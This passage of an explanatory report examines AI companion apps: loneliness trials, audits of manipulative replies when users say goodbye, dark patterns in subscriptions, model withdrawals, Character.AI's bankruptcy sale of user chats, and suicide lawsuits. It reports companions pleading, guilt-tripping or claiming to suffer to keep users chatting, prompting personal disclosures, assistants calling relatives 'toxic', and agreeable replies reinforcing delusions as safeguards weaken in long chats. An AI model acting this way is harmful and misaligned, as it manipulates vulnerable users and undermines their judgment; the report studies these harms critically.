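| Companions are a useful support | Lower | The same or more |
| Companions displace people | Perhaps lower at first, then higher | Falls before loneliness rises |

Repeated measurements help test for displacement because they show the order of events. If contact falls only after someone has become lonelier, the companion is less likely to be the cause. Zhang and colleagues also call for three or more surveys, frequent short questionnaires and continuous records of behaviour.

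People on the waiting list might use ChatGPT, which is free. Researchers can allow for this by randomly assigning an encouragement to use a companion, such as a free subscription, rather than the companion itself. Suppose the offer raises the share of people who use a companion from 20% to 50%, and average loneliness is 0.6 points lower in the group that received the offer. The offer changed the behaviour of 30% of people. If it affected loneliness only by changing whether they used a companion, it reduced those people's loneliness by an average of 0.6/0.3, or two points.

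The trial should also include groups that receive something else, such as phone calls, because showing that a companion is better than nothing doesn't show that it is better than a phone call. Researchers could repeat Li and colleagues' design with people who live alone, with a companion that remembers past conversations, and with human partners who never meet the participant in person. That would show whether the result depends on the students' brief meeting or their shared campus.

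Trials also have to be large to detect small effects. A trial needs about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, and about 1,570 for an effect of 0.1. Testing whether isolated people benefit while others end up worse off would take even more participants, because it means comparing the effect on isolated people with the effect on everyone else.

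None of these trials could ethically assign someone to spend four hours a day with a companion. Researchers could instead recruit people who already use one heavily and ask a randomly chosen half to cut down for a month while the rest carry on as before. If companions displace time with other people, those who cut down should start seeing others more. Their loneliness would be harder to interpret in the first weeks, when they may be sad simply because they miss the companion.

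## Do companion products manipulate their users?

Some AI companions respond to a goodbye by pleading with the user to stay, including when the user wants to spend less time with them. Whether this is manipulation is easier to judge after distinguishing manipulation from persuasion and ordinary warmth.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes three main ways of defining manipulation: as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure that falls short of coercion. Each definition misses some cases. Trickery, for example, doesn't cover guilt trips that are obvious to their targets, as they often are, or nagging that involves no lies. A workable definition that combines the three is influence that works by deceiving or by exploiting emotion or weakness, instead of by giving reasons.

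Suppose Maya tells her companion at eleven o'clock that she is going to bed.

| Reply | Kind of influence |
|---|---|
| "Sleep well. I hope the early shift goes quickly." | Warmth, with no attempt to change her plan |
| "You asked me to remind you that the rent is due tonight." | Persuasion, by a true and relevant reason to stay up |
| "Please don't go. I get so frightened when you leave." | Manipulation, by an invented fear that plays on her sympathy |

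The warm reply also affects Maya's feelings, so emotion alone doesn't make a message manipulative. She may have chosen a warm personality in the settings because she likes it. Kirk and colleagues' trial showed that warmth can deepen attachment, but it is manipulative only when the product uses it to get her to do something without giving her a good reason.

### Can a product manipulate without anyone intending it?

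A company might let an algorithm test different notifications and keep whichever bring people back. The algorithm could end up sending guilt-inducing messages that nobody at the company wrote or approved. Philosophers disagree about whether this is manipulation, because some definitions require intent.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes incentive, intent, covertness and harm. Under its definitions, a system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour increases its reward during training. It has intent only if it does something like planning how the behaviour will serve an objective. A model can also pick up manipulative language without either, by imitating the human writing it learned from, which includes many examples of clingy romantic partners.

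The mechanism is the best guide to whether a message is manipulative. If only the maker's intent counted, a company could avoid the charge by never checking what its training rewards. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues, however, that someone can manipulate by aiming to get their way while being reckless about how they do it, and that description could fit such a company. If only the effect counted, the plea to Maya would be manipulative only on nights when she stayed. The effect still matters for judging how much harm a message does, and the maker's intent for judging how much blame the company deserves.

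*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes harm in the process from harm in the outcome. In nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, most participants discussed public policy, money or health with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one view. In one condition, the researchers also told it to use manipulative tactics. How often the model used such tactics did not consistently predict whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour. The model wasn't acting as a companion, but the finding suggests that counting manipulative messages in an audit may reveal little about how many people they affect.

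### What companions reply to a goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) provides the best-known evidence on companions. The researchers first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots or just close the app. In three sets of real conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% contained a farewell, as did more than half of the longest conversations on some of the services.

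The researchers then audited six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion before sending a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". They did this 200 times per app, and two of the researchers judged whether each reply to the goodbye was manipulative.

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
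| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The paper's figure of 37.4% is the average for the five apps that used such tactics. The average falls to 31.2% when Flourish, a wellness app that did not use them, is included. The most common tactic was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon. Others were claiming that the companion would suffer, demanding an answer, hinting at something the user would miss, describing physically holding the user back, and continuing as if the user had not said goodbye.

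These replies came after only four exchanges, so they don't require a long relationship. The abstract's phrase "real farewells" is misleading, because the researchers sent the goodbyes themselves. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, they used popular characters that appeared on the screen, so a possessive reply may reflect the character's script more than a general policy of the app. That explanation is weaker for Replika, where the researchers set up a new companion each time.

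### Why people stayed

To measure the effect of these replies, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4. Each person then sent a goodbye and received one of six replies, chosen at random. Participants could leave immediately or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. The researchers paid for the extra time but didn't mention this beforehand, so participants had no financial reason to stay.

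In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read the same kinds of reply in an imagined conversation and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app and to criticise it to others. The table shows the results alongside the share of the audit's manipulative replies that used each tactic.

| Reply | Share in audit | Messages sent after goodbye | Seconds stayed | Intent to quit (0–100) | Intent to criticise (0–100) |
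|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | – | 0.23 | 16 | 46 | 35 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 15.5% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 | 36 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 13.4% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 | 67 |
| "I didn't even get an answer!" | 19.8% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 | 52 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 | 39 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21.1% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 | 62 |

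All five tactics kept people chatting longer than the neutral goodbye. The paper's headline 14-fold increase is in the number of messages sent after a reply that hinted at something more to say. That reply added about three messages and 82 seconds on average. The most common tactic in the apps was also one of the least effective, which fits Akbulut and colleagues' finding that the tactics used most often are not always the most successful.

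People stayed for reasons other than enjoyment. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint. Anger helped explain why people wrote more after every tactic, but not how long they stayed. Some wrote back to complain, and one asked, "Are you threatening me?" In 75.4% of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, the person said again that they wanted to leave. Many were polite, including one who reassured the chatbot that it had "been more than enough".

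That politeness makes the size of the effect harder to interpret. The neutral reply closed the conversation, while most of the manipulative ones asked a question or left something unfinished. The experiment didn't test an honest reply that also invited an answer, such as "Would you like a reminder about this tomorrow?" Users may therefore have sent some of the extra messages out of courtesy, as they would have after any open-ended reply.

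In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen. It raised curiosity but not enjoyment. None of the experiments involved people who already had a companion, so the results can't show how the tactics affect someone who has talked to the same character every night for a year.

### What the tactics could cost a company

The possessive and needy replies could hurt a company. People who read them were much more inclined to quit the app and warn others about it, and more likely to think the company deserved to be sued. The demand for an answer also made people more inclined to quit the app and criticise it, but less strongly.

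The hint kept people longest and had none of these drawbacks. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that such subtle tactics may escape detection. But people in their study rated the hint as more manipulative than the neutral goodbye, so they seem to have noticed the tactic and not minded much. Either way, a company that wanted people to stay would have little reason to expect a backlash.

The evidence for these costs comes from people imagining an app made by a fictional company, and the study did not measure actual cancellations or lawsuits. Someone who says they would quit may not do so, particularly if they are fond of the character.

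### Other ways of using the bond

#### Claiming to suffer

De Freitas argues that the urge to give care, which an AI companion may divert from other people, also makes it harder to say goodbye to a companion that claims to be in distress. A user who leaves gives up a source of comfort and also seems to abandon someone in need. He suggests that older people who have lost family or pets may be especially vulnerable, since they have fewer others to look after.

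The experiment gives this idea little support so far. The reply that claimed to need the user kept people chatting for less time than any other tactic, and guilt didn't explain why anyone stayed. But the participants had known the chatbot for only 15 minutes, and the theory is about people who are attached to a chatbot. De Freitas predicts that pleas will work better if researchers first deliberately increase users' attachment, which an experiment could test.

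#### Selling through the character

*Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) recorded 276 instances of dark patterns across Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. Dark patterns are designs that steer users towards what benefits the company at the users' expense. One researcher followed a script through the November 2025 version of each app, including buying a subscription and starting to cancel it, and two people independently annotated most of the recordings.

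Some of these are familiar from shopping apps, such as a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny close button. Others used the user's relationship with the companion. Replika showed the user's companion in the background of its subscription screens, and the companion reacted happily when the user bought things for it. Paradot announced that the character was forming memories, then asked for an upgrade when the user tried to see them. Replika, Linky and Paradot also gave the relationship a level, and higher levels unlocked features such as greater "intimacy".

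The annotators sometimes disagreed about where marketing became manipulation. In one such case, a character thanked the user for a purchase. A shop assistant would do the same, but the thanks may affect the user more when they come from a character the user regards as a partner.

#### Drawing out secrets

Replika's companion has a "diary" that the user can read, describing what it did and thought while the user was away. Rauh and colleagues found that some entries seemed to encourage the user to talk about particular subjects and reveal more about themselves. As in the experiments on self-disclosure described earlier, one disclosure may prompt another, but here the user may be revealing true information in response to an invented entry.

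Prompting users to disclose personal information is a risk to privacy as well as a way to build closeness. Linky's and Nomi's policies allowed the companies to use data for "any purpose". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a companion app where some users had formed romantic attachments and the bot was sometimes used to collect personal data or sell services. Rauh and colleagues' audit shows that a product can prompt disclosure, but it doesn't show how much more people disclosed or what the companies did with the information.

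#### Discouraging other relationships

A companion could isolate someone by criticising their friends, or by agreeing when the person says they no longer need friends. The CoMPASS benchmark (see the section on attachment) mainly tests for agreement. Singh and colleagues compared matched conversations in which a simulated user either did or didn't try to deepen the bond.

When the user treated the assistant as a person, a loved one and a replacement for other people at once, six of the eight general assistants encouraged the bond significantly more. On a scale from 0 to 3, the increase ranged from 0.24 for GPT-5 to 0.85 for Gemini 3 Flash. The two Claude models showed no clear increase. Gemini's replies to the simulated widower included "you are never 'gone' from my perspective". But with GPT-5.2 as the judge, only four of the eight increases were significant. The judges also agreed only moderately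 on whether a reply endorsed the assistant as a substitute for people, so the benchmark is weaker evidence on isolation than on attachment in general.

*CompanionSafe* (2026) tested ten models in companion roles and found that risks grew as conversations went on. Models that were safe overall could still fail on harms specific to relationships, so a general safety score is a poor guide to how a model will behave as a companion.

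In some real conversations, assistants have turned users against other people. For *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could distort someone's beliefs, replace their moral judgment, or lead them to act against their own values. In some, the assistant labelled a partner or relative "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user what to do about the relationship without asking what they wanted from it. In others, it wrote romantic messages that users appeared to send word for word. Some later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me".

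Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, though rates were higher when people discussed relationships. Many of these users had asked for a verdict or a script, so the assistant weakened their judgment by doing what they asked, which isn't always manipulation. The researchers mostly measured potential harm, because transcripts rarely show what users did next.

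A companion can also draw someone away from other people without criticizing them. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), one participant said that her chats with a companion had made her less keen to talk with her boyfriend. By her account, the chats competed with him for her attention, which can happen without the companion encouraging it.

### From revenue to replies

The companies' commercial interests are easy to document. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai carried advertising when De Freitas and colleagues audited them, and every app in the audit except Flourish sold premium extras. HiWaifu played a full-screen video advertisement each time Rauh and colleagues' tester opened a chat. Replika, Linky and Paradot gave users in-app currency for returning each day. These rewards are deliberate features, so they are good evidence that the companies wanted people to use the apps often.

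It is much less certain that the companies wanted their characters to plead. Neither audit had access to the apps' training data, instructions or internal targets. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the farewells came from training, developers' prompts, or an unplanned side effect of adapting the models.

Training could teach a model to use guilt or suspense without anyone asking for it. Suppose a company rewards a model for the number of messages a user sends in the next ten minutes. Based on the experiment, hinting that it had more to say would earn the model 3.60 points and a polite goodbye would earn 0.23, so training would strongly favour the hint. If the company instead rewarded enjoyment, both replies would score about the same, roughly 57 out of 100. Carroll and colleagues add that rewarding results over a longer period gives a system more opportunities to manipulate, because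 it can change someone's habits gradually.

Users' approval can be a poor safeguard. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe potential to weaken their judgment. They also tested a preference model, which predicts the replies people will favour and is used to train assistants. Anthropic had trained this model to give high scores to helpful, honest and harmless replies, but it sometimes scored riskier replies higher. Training on approval could therefore encourage such conversations, but the study does not show that it caused the ones examined.

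An app's source of revenue doesn't determine its behaviour on its own. Among the apps with advertising, PolyBuzz used manipulative farewells more than four times as often as Chai. The audit found none in Flourish, a public benefit corporation's mental health app, which shows that a companion can let people leave without manipulating them. But Flourish was the only such app in the audit, so its purpose, ownership, model or instructions could each explain the difference.

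### Did the users choose it?

Many adults use companions for role-play and know that they are talking to software. Someone who picks a jealous vampire may want it to beg them not to leave. Linky has a category for possessive and obsessive characters. Philosophers recognise that manipulation can be harmless in such settings, as when a play manipulates its audience's emotions or a footballer feints. Sarah Buss goes further and argues that people wouldn't reasonably reject all manipulation, because romance often depends on it.

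Sharma and colleagues describe Claude users who called the assistant "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. The researchers accept that adults sometimes choose to give up authority in a relationship, and consider such deference harmful only if it distorts the user's beliefs or leads the user to act against their own values.

The argument is strong as long as the influence stays inside the story. The vampire begging Maya's character not to leave the castle is part of the plot she chose, but if it begs when Maya types that she has work in the morning, it affects her sleep. Choosing a possessive character doesn't mean agreeing to let it override her real decisions. A product could respect both choices by breaking character when a user clearly steps out of the story.

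People also need accurate information to make a choice, and Rauh and colleagues found that the apps often failed to provide it. All five delayed or obscured information about what cost money. Some exaggerated what their characters could do, for example by claiming they had "infinite" memory. HiWaifu and Linky displayed sexual content on their opening screens whether or not the user had asked for it. Linky sent dozens of notifications a day, and turning them off involved at least four settings on two screens.

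Another defence is that many companies gain nothing from longer conversations. Suppose Maya pays $20 a month and each hour of chat costs the company 10 cents to run. If she goes from 20 hours a month to 40, the company makes $2 less. This is a good reason not to assume that every companion tries to maximise the time users spend chatting. But the company earns another $20 if a plea from the companion stops her from cancelling. It therefore still has a strong incentive to prolong her relationship with the companion, even though a flat subscription weakens its incentive to prolong each conversation.

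Rauh and colleagues told each companion that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's replied, "Wait, please don't go! I value our friendship and would miss you deeply". Replika's asked why the user wanted to cancel their chats, and Linky's asked, "Why would you do that?" HiWaifu's made a mildly guilt-inducing remark and then walked away, while Paradot's sent only a picture of its expressionless face. The researchers tried this once per app and didn't test whether such replies stop real subscribers from cancelling.

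## What happens when a companion is changed or withdrawn?

The company that runs a companion can end the relationship at any time, even though the companion may plead with a user not to cancel. The company also controls the model, the standing instructions and the stored memory, and changing any of these can change the character. Maya's companion could be affectionate one night and formal the next morning, even if she hadn't changed any settings.

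| Part of the companion | Can the user take it elsewhere? |
|---|---|
| The model | No, unless its developer has published it for download |
| The company's own instructions | No |
| Instructions the user wrote | Yes, by copying them |
| Memory | In part, since ChatGPT users can read a summary but not the entire profile |
| Past conversations | Usually, by exporting them |

People have to export their conversations while the company still has them. OpenAI warns that an export can't restore chats a user has already deleted. According to the privacy company DeleteMe, deleting a Character.AI account permanently removes access to its chats and characters.

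An export also doesn't contain the companion itself. If Maya gave three years of conversations to another product, the new model could look up her job interview and her sister's name, but it would joke and console her differently. An exact copy would need the same model, instructions and settings. Someone could in principle make one with a downloadable model, such as the Llama model in Kirk and colleagues' trial, but not with a model that a company keeps on its own servers.

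*Deletion, Departure, Death* (Banks, 2024) reports a survey of 58 users of Soulmate, a companion app that closed in 2023. Their reactions to the closure ranged from indifference to something like bereavement, and some tried to rebuild their companion on another app.

### Replika in 2023

In February 2023, Luka, the company behind Replika, removed erotic role-play from its companions. Luka had advertised the feature, but some users had complained of unwanted sexual advances. Around the same time, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children. Companions that had acted as romantic partners now deflected any advance. Moderators of a Replika forum on Reddit posted suicide-prevention resources.

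De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues studied users' reactions to the update in *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), first through posts and then through experiments. Many users felt that their companion had become someone else. Those who felt this more strongly mourned more and valued the new version less. In the experiments, users also expected to mourn losing their companion more than losing other products. The companions had kept their names, faces and stored memories, so a change in behaviour was enough to make some people feel bereaved.

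People who post about a loss are probably more upset than those who don't, and imagined grief may differ from real grief. Some of the anger was about losing a feature people had paid for. The study is good evidence that the grief was real for some users, but it can't show how common that grief was or how long it lasted.

In March 2023, Luka let people who had joined before February return to the earlier version.

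### GPT-4o in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning on 7 August 2025, the day it launched GPT-5. Many users complained that the new model was colder, and some wrote that they had lost a friend. Within about a day, chief executive Sam Altman said paying subscribers would get GPT-4o back. He later promised "plenty of notice" before any future withdrawal.

In *"Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human"* (2026), Lai analysed 1,482 social media posts from the protest. Some people had built their work around GPT-4o, while others treated it as a companion. Lai found that taking away people's choice of model helped turn private complaints into a collective campaign about users' rights. Because the sample consists of posts about the protest, it can't show what share of GPT-4o's users were attached to the model.

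On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, 15 days later. The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that newer models and personality settings now offered much of what people had liked about it. But 0.1% is still hundreds of thousands of people. By then, only paying subscribers could normally choose GPT-4o, so the share was higher among those who had the option.

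### Character.AI's bankruptcy

In both of those cases, the company survived and could reverse its decision, but Character.AI's users could lose the whole service. On 12 October 2026, its parent company, Character Technologies, filed for Chapter 11, a US procedure in which a company deals with its debts, and may sell its assets, under court supervision. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company cited "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". It had earlier settled lawsuits over teenagers' deaths. It hoped to find a buyer who would keep the platform running, and said it would otherwise wind it down.

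#### The two sales

Disney made the opening bid for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property, along with some of the company's legal claims. This would not have kept the app running. On 14 November, Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the opening bidder for the platform. The bidder offered $10 million in cash and would take on some of the company's liabilities. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reports that the bidder had existed for one day. Character.AI asked the court to keep the bidder's financial backer confidential. According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, the judge required the company to name the backer, which was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

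The auction took place on 1 December. The next day, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company named Smirks and Pangs as the winning bidder for the platform, with a bid of over $32 million "in cash and other valuable consideration". The cash part was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won its licence for $20 million. Immersive Holdings can buy the platform if the sale to Smirks and Pangs is not completed.

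Neither sale is final. The court has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete both sales around 31 December if the judge approves them.

#### What the states asked for

Whoever buys the platform also gets its users' conversations. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026) reports more than 21 million American accounts, more than 2.1 million of them belonging to users registered as minors. Hong adds that the data include IP addresses, location-related information and internal risk scores for users the company had flagged.

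American bankruptcy law restricts the sale of personal data if the company's privacy policy forbids it. Character.AI maintained that its policy allowed the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, countered that the company had told users it wouldn't sell their data. The dispute led to the appointment on 18 November of a consumer privacy ombudsman, who advises the court on such sales.

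In October, 39 states and the District of Columbia set out nine conditions for any buyer. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found that Character.AI's draft sale contract contained none of them. By late November the coalition had grown to 41 states and the District. It asked the court to reject the proposed terms and the opening bidder, or at least to keep children's conversations and other sensitive data out of any sale. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, reports that the states also wanted to exclude models trained on such data.

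The company's December announcement met some of these demands.

| What the states wanted | What the company announced on 2 December |
|---|---|
| No sale of minors' chats, including those of users who have since turned 18 | Accounts of under-18 users and their data will not go to the buyer |
| No sale of other sensitive user data | Other users' information moves with the platform |
| No sale of models trained on sensitive data | The sale includes the AI models |
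| A buyer who honours users' opt-outs | No mention of opt-outs |
| Safeguards that state laws require | The buyer is "committed" to high safety and privacy standards |

Excluding under-18 accounts is a substantial concession, but it misses some conversations that people had as children. A 19-year-old who confided in a character at 16 may now have an adult account that contains those conversations, and a child who gave a false age may have an account registered as an adult's. In the announcement, the company doesn't say whether or when it will delete the excluded accounts.

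The company objected to reports that it was selling data to "a data buyer". It said it was transferring the information so that people could keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. This is a fair reason for people who still want their companion, since a companion without its history would be another loss to them. But someone who tried the app for a week in 2023 gains nothing from the transfer, and the buyer may still get their chats.

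#### What the company offered its users

The October announcement said that the service and paid subscriptions would continue for now, and explained how to export data or delete an account. It linked to a page of resources for anyone who needed support, but didn't mention grief or explain how to prepare for losing a companion. The December announcement didn't link to any support, though by then the platform was likely to survive.

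The company had done more in late 2025, when it ended open-ended chat for under-18s. According to KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*, the company consulted experts in teenagers' online safety, limited daily chat time before the cut-off, and gave young users lists of other forums and mental health resources. A bioethics professor at Berkeley still feared that the loss could lead some of them to self-harm or suicide, and asked California to issue a public warning. The state's health department then published its own list of support services.

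Some teenagers grieved despite these preparations. One wrote, "I cried over it for days", according to Newser's *Teens Are Mourning Their AI Chatbots* (2025). Their grief doesn't show that the gradual approach failed, because nobody knows how they would have reacted to a sudden cut-off.

### Which remedies would help?

#### Notice and gradual withdrawal

Notice lets people save their conversations, look for other support and say goodbye. Giving notice also costs a company little when it is withdrawing a model to save money or simplify its products. Fifteen days may be enough to export a file, but it is short notice for someone who talks to the same character every night. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, however, some people who chose to say goodbye felt worse afterwards.

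Gradual withdrawal could mean shorter daily sessions, or a period when the old and new versions are both available. An overlap would let Maya compare the two and return to the familiar one on a bad day. Trials comparing sudden and gradual withdrawal seem to be lacking, so the case for either method rests mostly on common sense. When a company is retiring a model anyway, researchers could run such a trial by randomly assigning users to different timetables.

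#### Export

Companies should let users export their companion data, because it costs little and gives people a record they can keep. A useful export would include the conversations, the character's description and the full memory. It wouldn't restore the model's manner, and users could put their privacy at risk by uploading years of confessions to a less careful company.

#### Deletion before a sale

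Deleting everything before a sale would protect privacy best but destroy the history that attached users want to keep. The company could instead ask each adult to choose between transfer, export and deletion, then delete the accounts of anyone who didn't answer by a deadline. The original Smirks and Pangs bid instead depended on a court order moving the chats without further consent (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*). Asking for consent would probably lower the price, leaving less for creditors.

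Deleting chats may not remove them from a model trained on them. Jones notes that Character.AI acknowledges training on people's interactions, and that models can sometimes reveal personal information from their training data. The states cited cases in which the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, made companies destroy models built on improperly obtained data. One such order, in 2022, concerned a weight-loss app for children. Destroying a companion model, however, could take away characters that millions of adults still use.

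#### A duty to keep the service running

A permanent duty to keep a companion running would be hard to justify. It would require a company to maintain an outdated model indefinitely, and a bankrupt company couldn't pay for it. It would be more practical to require companies to set aside enough money to run the service for, say, 90 days after announcing its closure. Britain already requires companies that sell package holidays to protect their customers in case the company collapses.

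### When the change is meant to make users safer

A company may need to change a model because people are attached to it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter people excessively, and began withdrawing the update within days. A long notice period would have exposed more people to the problem. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that mental health experts had compared GPT-4o with an updated GPT-5 on difficult conversations involving emotional reliance, and found that the newer model gave 42% fewer undesirable answers. OpenAI defined "undesirable", and the test didn't measure what happened to users, but the result is a reason not to keep the older model merely because people love it.

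Letting existing users keep the old version, as Luka did, and as OpenAI did for six months, respects adults who know what they want. But the people who stay will tend to be the most attached, and may include those most at risk from a model that encourages dependence. A general duty to preserve popular companions could also reward companies for making their products hard to leave.

Companies can sometimes fix the dangerous behaviour without changing the rest of the character. Maya's companion could stop pleading with her to stay up and still remember her shifts and tease her about her cooking. This is harder when a model's traits are linked, as warmth and sycophancy were in Kirk and colleagues' tests. But since attachment peaked at moderate warmth, a company could probably remove the worst flattery and keep what people value most.

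Urgent dangers justify changing a companion immediately and giving users an explanation and support afterwards. For less urgent dangers, a company could fix the specific behaviour at once and give notice before retiring the whole model. It should also publish its reasons and evidence, because users can't otherwise tell whether a change was made for safety or to cut costs. OpenAI mainly cited low use when it retired GPT-4o in 2026.

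## How do companions fail people in crisis, and do safeguards help?

People talk to companions when they are thinking about suicide or losing touch with reality, and this is the most urgent reason to change how companions work. Families have sued Character.AI and OpenAI over deaths that followed such conversations. Both companies have since added safeguards, and outside researchers have begun to test them.

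### The deaths and the lawsuits

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida who had been struggling with his mental health, died by suicide in 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI that October, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Juliana Peralta, from Colorado, began using AI chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year, according to McQue's *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (2026). Her family also sued Character.AI.

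In January 2026, Character.AI, its two founders and Google, which had rehired the founders, agreed to settle Garcia's suit. They also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to ABC17 News, which said the terms were not immediately available. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) notes that the judge in Garcia's case had earlier treated the chatbot as a product for liability purposes. The case ended before trial, so no court decided whether the chatbot contributed to her son's death.

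Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT "pulled Adam deeper into a dark and hopeless place", the Los Angeles Times (2025) reports. They also allege that it urged him not to tell adults what he was going through, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Encouraged Suicidal Teen Not To Seek Help, Lawsuit Claims*. OpenAI denies causing his death. In its court filing, described in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company says ChatGPT directed him more than 100 times to seek help and that he had reported having suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it.

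Another case involves a victim who never used the product. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut in 2025. Plaintiffs suing over the deaths claim that ChatGPT reinforced his delusions about her over months of conversations (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025). In April 2026, a federal judge let one suit proceed alongside a similar one in state court. The ruling dealt with the overlap between the two cases and did not decide the facts (Courthouse News, *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*).

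A San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in February 2026. By July there were about two dozen, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50, according to *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026). One of the newest cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His father told KQED that ChatGPT had led Mathias to believe that someone with his character was bound to suffer.

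Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states mainly accuse the company of calling its products safe when they were harmful, especially to children. The states also argue that OpenAI used flattery and imitated emotion to make people dependent, and collected children's data without proper consent. A state that sues over misleading safety claims may be able to win without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death.

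| Claim | Where it stood in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A chatbot contributed to a particular death | Families allege it. OpenAI denies it in Raine's case, and Character.AI settled |
| OpenAI misled the public about safety | Nine states allege it |
| ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations | OpenAI admits it |
| ChatGPT can reinforce a dangerous false belief | OpenAI admits that it could |

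One of these cases can reveal how a conversation goes wrong, but even if a court upheld every allegation, it wouldn't show how often such harm occurs. Worldwide, roughly nine people in every 100,000 die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 90,000 of a product's billion users would die by suicide each year even if the product had no effect on anyone, and many would leave troubling conversations behind. People whom a chatbot talked out of suicide also have no reason to sue. The trials of companions and well-being can't show how often the harm occurs either, because a few hundred volunteers are unlikely to include many people in acute danger.

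### Four ways a conversation goes wrong

#### Safeguards weaken

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). The company admitted that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might give a helpline number when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that violates those safeguards.

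Companions may fail people in crisis partly because, after several hundred messages, the company's instructions make up only a small part of the context. If the assistant has been affectionate and compliant throughout, it will most likely continue that way.

A long conversation also gives the assistant more chances to fail. Suppose it responds safely to 99% of risky messages, and each response is independent. Over 100 such messages, the chance that it responds unsafely at least once is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Starting a new chat can also be a problem because the assistant may no longer have the earlier warning signs.

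#### Agreement feeds a delusion

OpenAI gives the example of someone who hasn't slept for two nights and says they are invincible and can drive around the clock. The model might treat this as play and ask curious questions, which could strengthen the belief. That reply then becomes part of the context for the next reply. The user returns with a more elaborate version of the belief, and an agreeable assistant helps fill in the details.

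An assistant's memory can carry a user's delusion into the next day's conversation. Warmth may add to the danger, since the model Kirk and colleagues steered became more sycophantic as it became warmer. But a transcript in which an assistant agrees with a delusion doesn't show that the assistant started it. Someone who is becoming psychotic may talk to a chatbot more because of the illness.

#### Role-play hides a plea for help

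A user who writes "this is my last night" during a story may be speaking for a character or about themselves. A model instructed to stay in character may just continue the story. A friend who knew the user might notice that the character's troubles closely resemble the user's own.

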